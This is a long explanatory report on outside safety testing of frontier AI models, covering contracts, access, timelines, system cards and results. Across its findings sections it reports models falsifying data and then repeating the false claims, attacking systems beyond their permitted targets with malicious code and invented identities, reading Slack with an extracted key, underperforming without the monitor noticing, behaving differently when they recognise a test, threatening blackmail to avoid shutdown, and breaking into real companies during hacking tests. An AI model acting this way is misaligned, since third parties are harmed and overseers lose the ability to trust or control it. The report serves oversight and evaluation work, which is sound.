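The largest gap in the public record is the price of a safety test. Irregular, Gray Swan and Apollo do not publish what they charge a lab for an evaluation, and Vals has no public price list. The labs do not report what they spend on outside testing in their system cards either. It is therefore impossible to say whether a typical test costs a lab tens of thousands of dollars or several million, or whether the fee covers the staff time a thorough test needs.

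The vendors also don't disclose how much of their revenue comes from each lab, which matters more than how much they have raised. If OpenAI provided 5% of a vendor's revenue, the vendor could survive losing it as a client, but at 60% the loss might close the firm. The $80 million Irregular has raised would give it time to replace a lost client, though how long depends on its spending, which is also private.

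The best financial figures are for the organisations that take the least money from labs. METR's 2024 total is public because American nonprofits must file annual tax returns, while private American companies have no general duty to publish their accounts. Apollo's change of legal form therefore allows it to disclose less, and it came at the same time as Apollo took on investors and a product to sell.

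## How does a test before release run, from contract to system card?

OpenAI has published parts of its testing contracts and a long system card for GPT-6 Astra, so readers can follow most of the process. OpenAI keeps its testing fees private, and other labs have disclosed less than it has. No industry standard sets the order of the steps, and some can overlap.

### Choosing the tester and the task

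The lab decides whether to involve outside testers. In *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum's account of what its member labs do or have considered doing, the lab also chooses when and how deeply to involve them. The Forum suggests that a model far from any danger threshold may need only a targeted check of the lab's own work, while a model near a threshold might also benefit from independent tests. It also expects testers to show they can protect confidential material before they receive any.

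A tester can decline a job, but the lab decides whether to give it access. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, although the two had worked together before.

The lab and the tester then agree on the task. The Frontier Model Forum sorts these tasks into confirmation, robustness and supplementation. In confirmation, the tester checks work the lab has already done. It may rerun the lab's test, review whether the test measures the right thing, or examine the whole argument from the results to a claim that the model is safe. In robustness work, the tester applies its own methods, which can include attacks on the safeguards. In supplementation, the tester lends expertise to the lab's own assessment, for example by having biosecurity specialists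 help design a test.

These tasks leave the tester with very different amounts of freedom. Rerunning a lab's test often exposes mistakes, according to the Forum. The lab may have set the test up wrongly, or slightly rewording a question may change the score. But a rerun can't reveal a danger that the lab never thought to test for. OpenAI describes its independent evaluations as open-ended, with outside teams applying their own methods to a particular risk such as hacking or scheming. Google DeepMind's testers also choose their methods, according to the Future of Life Institute, but the lab's staff then rate how harmful the model's outputs are and write the reports.

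A tester can refuse a task it considers too narrow. The lab can then find another tester or go ahead without outside testing, so a refusal puts pressure on the lab only if the lab wants that tester's skills or reputation.

### Signing the confidentiality agreement

OpenAI's outside assessors sign a non-disclosure agreement before they see anything private. Excerpts OpenAI has published show that both the assessor's work and the terms of the agreement are confidential, so an assessor may need OpenAI's permission to tell readers what restrictions it worked under.

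One excerpt lifts most of the secrecy after two years, except for trade secrets. Another treats the outputs of "Non-Public Models" as confidential, which include any version or snapshot that OpenAI has not released by the time the tester wants to publish. Testers often work on a checkpoint that differs a little from the finished product. Read literally, the definition keeps results from that checkpoint confidential even after the product is released. OpenAI can give written approval to publish, and has done so for reports by METR and Irregular on GPT-5 and by Apollo Research on an earlier model, o1.

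A tester can refuse to sign the contract and test the model after release instead. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that evaluators who test a released model on their own may publish without OpenAI's approval. However, their findings come too late to affect the launch.

### What each level of access can show

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) divides access into three bands. The paper was produced for RUSI, a British defence think tank, with support from Google. With black-box access, a tester sends the model requests and reads its answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's inner workings or the chance to train it further. White-box access covers everything, including the training data and the weights, which are the numbers that make up the trained model.

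Four labs told the Future of Life Institute what level of access they gave outside testers in 2025, and none reported giving access to the weights. The differences that matter in practice are therefore mostly in which version of the model testers can query and what else the lab shows them.

**The public interface.** If a tester gets dangerous help through the interface that customers use, customers can probably get it too. If not, the safeguards held against the attacks tried, but the result doesn't show what the model could do without them. This level of access is therefore right for testing the product's overall defences, as Gray Swan did with Astra.

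Once the lab switches off the filters around the model, the tester can measure the model's own refusals, but those refusals still make it hard to measure what the model knows. SecureBio ran its capability tests on Astra without OpenAI's filters, but the knowledge scores it reported exclude the questions that the ordinary checkpoint refused. If a model refuses the most dangerous questions, its score on the rest may be a poor guide to how it would have answered the dangerous ones.

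A helpful-only model has been trained not to refuse, so when it fails a test, inability is a more likely explanation than when an ordinary model fails. But that extra training may also change what the model can do. When OpenAI had Astra predict how mutations affect a human protein, the ordinary version scored 0.40 and a helpful-only version scored 0.35. In a test of how well bat coronaviruses enter cells, the helpful-only version scored higher, 0.45 against 0.42. These gaps are small and may be chance. Still, a tester with both versions can use the higher score, as OpenAI did for the protein test. A tester with only one version can't know whether the other would have scored higher.

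Labs decide separately whether to show testers the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Without it, someone testing for deception can see what the model did but has much less evidence of why. Apollo could read Astra's reasoning but not that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had to use the older GPT-5.5 as the comparison when measuring how often Astra noticed it was being tested. Summaries of the reasoning are a weaker substitute, and UK AISI found that up to 80% of them were missing during its long simulated hacking tasks.

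**Training checkpoints.** Testers can measure a behaviour in the finished model, but they need several checkpoints from different points in training to find out when it appeared, which helps them look for the cause. OpenAI found that Astra's ability to control what it writes in its reasoning increased especially during reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. A model could use this ability to hide its plans from a monitor.

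Some safety claims rest on a lab's internal records, so outsiders cannot check them just by talking to the model. OpenAI reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation based on 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. To check this, an outsider would need the tasks and the labels an automatic monitor gave them.

Records of the training data would also help a tester check whether it included the test questions. UK AISI warned that such overlap might have inflated its estimate of how well Astra solves maths problems without written reasoning. But the Frontier Model Forum points out that documents describe how a lab intended its systems to work, which may not match how they work under pressure.

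Labs have good reasons to limit outside access. The dangers Hurel and colleagues list include theft of the model, stolen passwords, and access that continues after the test is over. They recommend ordinary security measures, such as giving each tester only the access the work requires, for a fixed time. Deciding what the work requires is difficult because the lab usually makes that judgement and there is no agreed minimum. A tester who thinks the access is too limited can ask for more, withdraw, or restrict its conclusions to what the access supports.

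### How long the tester gets

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared the outside testing of eight labs' models, using published documents and the labs' answers to a survey. It found no mention of outside testing for the models it examined from Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, so the table covers the other five labs. The longest continuous access OpenAI gave any outside tester before release was more than two weeks and at most three.

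| Lab and model | Longest access before release | Deepest access to the model | Did the lab name its testers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | More than 2 weeks, up to 3 | Filters off and refusal training removed | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | More than 3 weeks, up to 5 | Filters off | No |
| xAI, Grok 4 | More than 5 weeks | Filters off and no refusal training | No |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Not given | Filters off and no refusal training | Yes, one |
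| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Not given | Pre-release snapshots; filters not specified | Yes |

xAI looks the most generous, but this is hard to assess without knowing who its testers were or what they did. The figures also give each lab's maximum, so most of its testers may have had much less time. Limits on use matter as well. Google DeepMind and xAI allowed outside testers more requests than ordinary customers but still capped them, and a tester who quickly reaches a daily cap gets less from an extra week. Z.ai reported no such limits for its tester, an academy under China's industry ministry.

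Reported times for single tests have since been much shorter. Apollo spent three days on Astra in 2026, and it had fast access to a version with visible reasoning for only two of them. UK AISI also reported that limited time had reduced the depth of its work on whether people could monitor Astra, and it did not complete the part in which the model carries out long tasks with tools. OpenAI may not have cut its maximum since GPT-5, because other testers may have had longer. But Apollo did a large part of the outside work on deception in those three days, for the most capable model OpenAI had broadly released.

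The timing of a test also affects what it can change. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outsiders finished testing GPT-5 after the company had deployed it widely to its own staff, so their results could influence the public launch but not the decision to deploy internally. xAI and Z.ai said their outside tests finished before wide internal use. For Astra, OpenAI added alignment tests that a model must pass before staff can use it broadly, but it describes these as part of its internal controls and does not mention outsiders running them.

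### Draft findings, fixes and retests

The tester normally reports to the lab before the public hears anything. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, outside groups sent Anthropic summaries of their first findings, according to the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic then tried to reproduce the results on the earlier snapshots and the final version, and compared them with its own investigations. This is a sensible way to find out whether a problem survived the last stage of training, but it leaves the final check to the lab unless the outside tester also gets the final version.

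Testers have the most control over their own conclusions. Apollo told OpenAI that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment, because the model had so often recognised that it was being tested and the testing period was so short. OpenAI included this judgement in the system card, where readers might otherwise have taken the low rates as evidence of alignment. A tester can also decline to give a formal assessment, as Apollo did with Claude Opus 4.6.

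The lab decides what to fix and whether outsiders test the fix. After UK AISI found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5, OpenAI reported that it had dealt with the problem. But UK AISI could not properly check the final safeguards, and Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argues that the public had only OpenAI's word that the problem had been dealt with.

OpenAI also cited campaigns by external red-teamers, which it said had confirmed that the final safeguards blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak for hacking. The public knows of this evidence through OpenAI's description. UK AISI, which found the original weakness, could not confirm that it was gone and had no power to hold the release until it could.

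### Reviewing the text and deciding on release

OpenAI either writes its own summary of an outside test for the system card or prints an excerpt agreed with the tester. It shows testers its summaries before release so they can confirm the facts. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI has the final say over the card's contents. A tester can point out an error or refuse to agree to an excerpt, but OpenAI can still publish its own account. Anthropic also wrote its own summary of the outside findings on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

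Labs base the release decision on written safety frameworks, and the Frontier Model Forum describes a usual procedure with two stages, both run by internal teams. The lab first assesses whether the model is capable enough to cross a danger threshold. If it is, the lab adds safeguards and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Results from outside testers can inform either stage. A hacking test may help show that a model has crossed the threshold, and a successful jailbreak may show that the safeguards are too weak. In the Forum's account, testers have no vote on a release and no right to delay one.

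OpenAI's handling of Astra followed this pattern. Its policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, covers hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and AI that improves AI. Irregular's results contributed to Astra's hacking rating. For biology, OpenAI tied its numerical warning levels to tests it ran itself and treated outside testing as additional evidence. UK AISI's and Apollo's alignment results appear in a separate part of the system card, which gives no passing score for them.

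OpenAI staff then wrote an internal report on the safeguards, including details the company considers unsafe to publish. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group used the report to make a recommendation, and the company's leadership decided that the safeguards were good enough for a public launch. As OpenAI describes the process, no outside tester has a formal role in the leadership's decision. A tester could still have influenced it through its findings, or by making clear that it would publish a damning report if its contract allowed, but neither would have given it the power to stop the release.

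The EU's code of practice for the most capable models requires companies that sign it to use independent external evaluators, with some exceptions, and to give them adequate access and time. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, companies do not need the evaluators' consent to release a model.

### The outside tests of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI published the Astra card on 3 September 2026, the day it announced the release. The sections on prompt injection, alignment, monitoring and dangerous capabilities contain work by five named outside testers.

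| Tester | What it tested | Version and access | What the card reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan | Whether hidden instructions could hijack the model | Checkpoint with safeguards on | Average success rates for the attacks |
| UK AISI | Attacks beyond the permitted target, sabotage of safety research, and abilities that could help the model evade monitors | Version not stated; raw reasoning visible | Rates, examples of behaviour, and several limitations |
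| Apollo Research | Deception and sabotage in six simulated settings | Near-final version for three days, with visible reasoning for two | Figures for one of the six settings, and how often Astra recognised a test |
| SecureBio | Biological knowledge, long tasks and refusals | Ordinary and helpful-only checkpoints, plus two versions with safeguards | Scores on knowledge and tasks, but no refusal rates in the SecureBio section |
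| Irregular | Hacking, using three sets of challenges | Version and safeguards not stated | Number of challenges solved, success rates and estimated costs |

The level of detail varies a good deal. For SecureBio, a reader can tell which version produced most of the scores and whether the filters were on. OpenAI's summary of Irregular's testing doesn't specify whether Astra could refuse a task. If it could, refusals rather than a lack of skill might explain some of the 140 FrontierCyber challenges it failed to solve. The card gives the testing time for only one of the five, Apollo.

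Apollo's results are also the most selectively reported. The card gives precise figures for one setting, in which Astra helped with simulated research on the welfare of AI models and occasionally falsified data, but none for the other five. Readers can't tell whether those five produced nothing of interest or whether OpenAI and Apollo chose the most striking result to save space.

Some omissions are clearly justified. Irregular found previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases during its tests, and is still reporting them to the affected companies. Publishing the details would help attackers before the companies had fixed their products.

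Outsiders also contributed in less visible ways. OpenAI surveyed 14 external experts when it set provisional warning levels for its newest biology tests, and it invited 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists to a two-day workshop on the threats from future models. It also shared detailed scenarios of biological attacks with a few unnamed organisations for feedback. This work shaped what OpenAI looked for but was not an independent test of what Astra could do. OpenAI also mentions external testing for jailbreaks in the card's overview, but does not name the testers there.

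OpenAI kept revising Astra's system card after the release. On 9 September, within a week of launch, it expanded its account of the limits of its alignment tests, adding that a lack of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable in other settings. Later that month, it corrected scores on a medical test that it had set up wrongly.

OpenAI places each outside test beside its own tests of the same risk, which makes them easy to compare. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 instead has a short "External testing" section in the introduction, on page 11. The evaluations under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its counterpart to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, begin on the next page. The policy chapter includes a section on Risk Reports, Anthropic's assessments of its own risks, some of which METR has reviewed. Outside scrutiny can therefore bear on Anthropic's policy through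 reviews of these reports as well as through tests of a single model.

OpenAI and Anthropic also differed in how many outside testers they named for their 2025 models. The Future of Life Institute listed nine for GPT-5, whose tests ranged from biology and hacking to deception and jailbreaks. It listed two for Claude Sonnet 4.5, UK AISI and Apollo, which both looked for misalignment. Anthropic may have used others it did not name, but the publicly documented outside testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 was much narrower than that of GPT-5.

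## What have outside tests found, and have they changed releases?

Outside testers have found ways past models' safeguards, previously unknown flaws in widely used software, and models that deceive people or go beyond their instructions. In two of the six cases below, the lab reported improvements before release. In another, the results supported tighter limits on how people could use the model. In the other three, the lab published the finding and released the model without any visible change. There is no public evidence that any of the six findings delayed a release.

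### Fixes before release

In May 2025, Apollo Research advised Anthropic not to release an early version of Claude Opus 4, because the model schemed and deceived so often in Apollo's tests. Anthropic published the advice in the model's system card and released a later version the same month. The warning was unusually blunt, but it concerned a version still in training, so Anthropic could act on it without withdrawing a finished model. Anthropic's own tests are the main public evidence that the later version behaved better.

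The UK institute found its universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 closer to release. The only public evidence of a fix is OpenAI's own account. The jailbreak mattered because GPT-5.5 was good at hacking. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, it was one of the strongest models the institute had tested and the second to complete one of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks from start to finish.

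Labs can act on a jailbreak quickly because one working attack is enough to prove the weakness. After the fix, the lab can repeat the attack to see whether it still works. If it fails, the lab has stopped that attack and perhaps some close variants, though a determined attacker may find another.

### Tighter limits on use

Irregular's hacking tests supported OpenAI's decision to give GPT-6 Astra its highest danger rating for hacking. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges. Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14%, 15% and 17%.

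Irregular grades the challenges by how difficult it expects them to be. Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the grades are an imperfect guide to how hard a challenge is for a model. Neither model solved any of the seven challenges in the top grade, but seven is too few to show the limit of Astra's abilities.

Some successes also came under easier conditions than a real attacker would face. Astra found a flaw in the part of a common browser that runs websites' code, and used it to run its own code. But Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, the barrier that separates a web page from the rest of the computer. An attacker would normally need a second flaw to get past the sandbox.

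Irregular concluded that people could use Astra to do meaningful harm to real systems. OpenAI strengthened its protections against hacking and updated the programme that gives approved users fuller access to the model's abilities. It is hard to tell how much Irregular influenced these changes. OpenAI's own experts had already watched Astra break into hardened software, so the company would probably have set similar limits without an outside test. Irregular's results do make the rating easier for outsiders to believe, because they show a large improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol on the same challenges.

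### Findings without a visible change

In Gray Swan's test with 1,810 attacks, the estimated chance of hijacking Astra through hidden instructions was 8.5%. Astra did better in OpenAI's internal test, where it resisted 99.79% of attacks.

OpenAI's figure is an average over single attempts, while Gray Swan's is the chance that at least one of 15 attempts works. A model that fails 0.21% of the time would fail at least once in 15 independent attempts about 3% of the time. The difference in counting therefore explains part of the gap between the two figures, and differences between the attacks probably explain the rest.

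Gray Swan's attacks came from contests held in early 2026, well before Astra's release, so attackers who could adapt to Astra would probably do better. OpenAI says its own automated attacker, GPT-Red, helped make Astra more resistant than GPT-5.6 Sol. In its account of Gray Swan's test, OpenAI doesn't describe any further change to the model in response.

In Apollo's simulated research on the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. The second sample is small, but the difference is too large to be plausibly due to chance. Apollo also ran 20,000 trials in which the instructions explained how inaccurate data would harm the models' welfare, and Astra falsified nothing. But when Apollo asked follow-up questions about the earlier falsifications, Astra sometimes repeated the false claims or withheld a correction.

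OpenAI published these results with Apollo's caution about how little they proved, but it did not report changing the model because of them.

The UK institute found more serious misbehaviour in its simulated hacking exercise, where internet access seemed to be on by accident. In some runs, Astra attacked software projects that were not part of the exercise. It wrote malicious code for them, invented identities to deceive their developers, and made useful contributions to win their trust. Everything was simulated, so no real project came to harm.

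When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra behaved this way in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, the number fell to 2 of 500. Customers can therefore reduce the risk considerably by stating clearly what the model may access, although a clear prohibition did not eliminate it. Astra often asked the user for permission before acting, but it sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies. In some of those cases, its written reasoning showed that it had recognised them as automated.

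OpenAI had tested for a similar fault by giving Astra extremely hard hacking problems and planting an easier, forbidden target nearby. Astra never attacked that target. The UK institute's scenario therefore exposed a failure that OpenAI's test did not, which is good evidence for having outsiders design their own tests. OpenAI published both results and still concluded that Astra was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and safe enough to release. The institute's other results were more reassuring, as it found no case in which Astra sabotaged safety research unprompted.

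According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, a July 2025 report by the UK institute itself complained that many tests for scheming relied on anecdotes, had no control conditions, and led researchers to exaggerated conclusions. In one well-known example, Anthropic researchers gave models a fictional user's emails, and Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the user's affair unless he cancelled a plan to shut it down. The researchers had set out to produce blackmail and had closed off the model's other options one by one. They defended this as a way to show people what the risks look like.

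The two Astra tests avoid some of these faults. Apollo and the UK institute each changed the instructions and counted how often the behaviour changed, which gives some evidence of what causes it. Neither test measures how often Astra would misbehave in ordinary use.

A lab may also respond to a finding without saying so, for example by adding the tested scenario to the next model's training. Published responses may therefore undercount the changes labs have made.

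### Why short tests miss rare failures

A single failure is enough to show that a problem exists, but the strength of a finding of no failures depends heavily on how many times the tester tried.

If a tester makes 300 independent attempts to break a model's safeguards and none succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 1%. This is because, if the true rate were 1%, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be about 5% (0.99^300). A 1% rate would mean about 10,000 successes in a million similar attempts, and the test cannot rule that out.

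Dividing three by the number of attempts gives a quick estimate of this bound. To bring it down to one in a million, the tester would need about three million attempts without a success. Even then, the result would apply only to attempts like the ones in the test. Real attackers keep what works, so they may do much better than a fixed list of attacks.

A smaller test than Apollo's could easily have missed Astra's data falsification. At the rate Apollo found, 17 in 10,000 runs, a tester who stopped after 300 runs would have had a 60% chance of seeing none.

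Serious failures can be rarer still. In OpenAI's simulation of its staff's coding tasks, an automatic monitor flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about once in 1,600 tasks. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages on Slack, the workplace chat service, without asking for permission. At that rate, a test of 300 such tasks would have had an 83% chance of producing no flags.

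Apollo's work shows that software can run thousands of trials in a few days if the lab provides enough access. Other tests need specialists to design tasks and read the answers, so a few extra days matter more. NPR reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with Astra, but SecureBio received four. SecureBio cut back its assessment. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several testing organisations have adopted, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

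Even with that little time, SecureBio tested whether Astra could help someone get past the screening that companies use to catch orders for dangerous DNA. Astra's helpful-only version produced the first answer SecureBio had seen that earned full marks for both the quality of the strategy and its success. SecureBio's experts then read the answer and doubted that it would be efficient or reliable in practice, so the score alone would have made the danger look clearer than it was.

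### When a model recognises the test

More attempts don't help if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. Apollo reported early evidence of this in March 2025. It gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a biology test and let the model discover that its developers would remove some of its knowledge if it scored high. According to eWeek's *AI Caught ‘Scheming’ on Ethics Test*, the model mentioned being evaluated in 33% of its runs in one version of the test. In one run, it began by giving wrong answers on purpose, then concluded that the exercise was probably a test of ethics and that it should answer correctly.

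The model's written reasoning in that run shows that its honest answers depended, at least partly, on its guess about who was watching. A tester who read only the final answers would have missed this.

Newer models often recognise tests. In Apollo's 2026 tests, Astra's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5, an older OpenAI model, at the same level of reasoning effort. At Astra's highest level of effort, the figure was 50.6%. These figures can't be used with the 2025 result to show a trend, because the tests were different.

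Experiments suggest that models behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, describes experiments in which researchers changed how strongly a model recognised that it was being tested. Covert harmful behaviour became more common when they removed this recognition and less common when they added it. Because the researchers changed the recognition themselves, the result is stronger evidence than a correlation that recognition affects behaviour. It also means that tests of this kind tend to make a model look safer than it is.

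OpenAI has some evidence that Astra's recognition of tests does not explain all of its improvement. In OpenAI's coding simulation, Astra mentioned being evaluated in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI removed every task in which either model's reasoning showed signs of recognising a test, Astra still received about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol, close to the 53% difference across all tasks.

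This check works only if a model's written reasoning includes what it notices, and Astra has unusual control over its written reasoning. OpenAI measured this control by giving models instructions about their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. For reasoning of moderate length, Astra followed the instructions 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI told Astra not to think about a trivia question, its reasoning described sunlight on a wooden desk, but it still answered the question correctly.

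OpenAI also told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge without being caught. A monitor that read the model's reasoning detected fewer than 11% of its deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform secretly. The result shows what Astra can do when instructed and is not evidence that it underperforms unprompted, but it makes low scores on tests of dangerous abilities harder to trust.

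Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. In the UK institute's hacking exercise, Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked outside targets only after working out that they were fake, the test would be much weaker evidence that it would attack real ones. The institute is running further experiments to find out whether this happened. It is reluctant to dismiss the result because other labs' models have wrongly declared parts of an environment to be simulated before acting outside their permitted limits.

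Researchers have proposed several remedies. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* recommends that labs keep models' reasoning readable by people and strengthen protections after release. Apollo Research (2026) wants outside testers to have deeper access, including to the model's internals, where they might find signs that it recognizes a test even when it doesn't write this down. Better simulations would help too, but the UK institute's experience suggests that capable models notice small errors in them.

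Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, told NPR it was very difficult to ensure that test results mean much outside the specific settings tested. He still thought there was fairly strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks in pursuit of very long-term goals. Tests can support a claim like that better than a claim that a model will always behave well.

### What a test of the final version leaves out

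On 29 September 2026, Apollo Research argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face, because those incidents arose much earlier in development.

OpenAI's account of the incident supports this argument. In May and June 2026, OpenAI began training several research models it did not intend to release. In many of the training environments, it had not enabled internet access or communication between agents, but the agents found ways to get both. One of these models later drove the break-in. Outside testers who received only models meant for release would not have tested it. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Hobbhahn says that public release is no longer the important barrier because a smart, misaligned model can already do harm during training or internal tests.

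Apollo's claim is slightly too strong. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the incident also involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did release. When OpenAI later ran its planted-target test on GPT-5.6 Sol at the highest reasoning effort and without its usual safeguards, the model mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs. A well-chosen test of the finished model could have revealed a similar tendency. But OpenAI designed that test after the incident, when it knew what to look for, and a test at release would still have been too late to prevent harm during training.

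Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (July 2026) made the broader argument that a finished model could secretly pursue its own goals and still pass every test. Such a model would need to be good at choosing when to misbehave, and its reasoning would have to be too obscure for people to predict what it would do in other situations. If either condition fails, testers have a chance of catching the model.

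An earlier checkpoint might openly reason that it should please the people marking its work so that they leave its goals alone. Later training could teach the model to stop writing this down without removing the goal. The final version would then look better than the earlier one but be more dangerous. Testers with several checkpoints could see the reasoning appear and disappear.

The lab's own repairs could have the same effect. When staff see alarming reasoning, they may train the model on examples of more acceptable reasoning and continue. Each repair may be sensible, but repeating the process often enough may teach the model to produce reasoning that looks good to the lab. An outsider couldn't judge how much the final reasoning proves without knowing which repairs the lab had made.

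Apollo admits that it is very uncertain whether scheming would be easier to detect during training, and that a model might hide it throughout. Apollo also intends to run these assessments itself, so it would benefit if labs adopted the idea. Still, testers could work while training continued, so they would not delay the release.

Testing the model alone also reveals little about the systems a lab uses to control it internally. In the summer of 2026, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research examined OpenAI's monitoring. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. A pre-release test of what the model knows or refuses would not have found this flaw.

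There is still a good case for testing at release, because that is when people who want to misuse the model get access to it, and the safeguards against them may not be complete until shortly beforehand. The UK institute found its attack on GPT-5.5 by testing those safeguards, which a test of an early training checkpoint would not have covered. The Frontier Model Forum considers outside assessments especially valuable when a model relies on new kinds of protection. It also points to highly specialised or classified subjects, where a lab may lack the data or expertise to test the model itself.

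The UK AI Security Institute proposes testing at intervals throughout a model's life. It would test a model when it exceeds the best previous results on general benchmarks, during training or after release. It would test again when the model gains new features, or when outside advances, such as new software for running agents, let users get more from the same model. A test that found no problems at release would then be valid only until the model, or what people can do with it, changed significantly.

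## What went wrong when several labs relied on Irregular?

In 2026, some outside tests harmed organisations that had no part in them. Irregular ran hacking tests for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta in simulated networks that should have been cut off from the internet. Some were still connected, and models from all four labs used the connection to break into real computer systems.

### How the break-ins came to light

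The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model searches for a hidden "flag" on a fictional target's network. Labs usually run these tests with the filters that block hacking turned off, so the closed network was the main protection for everyone outside the test.

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that on 23 July the company began searching its own records for similar incidents and, after the first worrying signs, stopped all its hacking tests the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. It contacted Irregular and the three affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it had reached by then had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic did not name any of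 the three, and a spokesperson declined to identify them, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

Each incident involved a different model. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into and took data from a real company with the same name as its fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, and then got into a security company's infrastructure. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application and stopped when it identified the target as real.

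Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July, two days after hearing from Anthropic, that an OpenAI model had broken into a real website. OpenAI made this public on 4 August. Meta disclosed on 6 August that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had got into an outside company's systems. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (2026) reports that Meta blamed a configuration error by the testing firm.

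Anthropic's first search had missed some transcripts. Anthropic staff found a fourth incident in August while collecting records for METR. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third parties' systems after failing to abort its task. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking, and found no other case as serious as these four.

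Google was the last lab to speak publicly, confirming on 18 September a Wall Street Journal report that Gemini had got into three companies' systems during an Irregular test in May (Hindustan Times, *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*). Irregular says it had told all the affected labs in late July. Google said it had no need to announce the matter because its safety checks had worked as intended and Gemini had stopped by itself each time (ETV Bharat, *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test*, 2026). However, Gemini had already entered all three systems by the time it stopped.

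| Lab | Model | When it happened | When the lab disclosed it | Who was affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January | September | Third parties, number not given |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5, internal research model | From April | 30 July | Three organisations |
| Google | Gemini | May | 18 September | Three companies |
| OpenAI | Not named | Not given | 4 August | One website |
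| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 | Not given | 6 August | One company |

Constantin (2026) points to the gap between the first and last disclosures in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*. The companies whose systems Gemini entered waited even longer to hear if Google told them only after Irregular's warning, but Google has not said when it told them.

Manifold Security, which sells protection for AI agents, has compiled a list of 59 incidents in which agents did unintended harm. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the median time from the first harmful action to disclosure in these incidents was 70 days. By comparison, Google took at least 110 days, and Anthropic took at least seven months to disclose the January case, though it did not know about the case for most of that time.

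### Which OpenAI incidents involved Irregular

OpenAI's own accounts show that some news reports were wrong to blame Irregular for the Hugging Face break-in too. The Next Web's *Three labs, three breaches, one vendor* (2026) and eSecurity Planet both list it among the incidents at the firm.

OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face break-in places the whole episode in an internal evaluation environment. The agents got out through a previously unknown flaw in software that OpenAI hosted itself. OpenAI's 4 August statement about outside tests says the incidents it describes are separate from the one at Hugging Face. The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* makes the same distinction.

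The website break-in is therefore the only OpenAI incident publicly tied to Irregular. The 4 August statement also covers a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which models from OpenAI and another lab went beyond their permitted targets 19 times, including twice by GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access but had not told them clearly how they could use it.

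These differences affect who was at fault. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents got past a barrier that OpenAI had built, whereas Irregular's tests had no barrier. Axios corrected its story on Anthropic's incidents to say that the models had not "escaped".

### What the lab and the vendor believed

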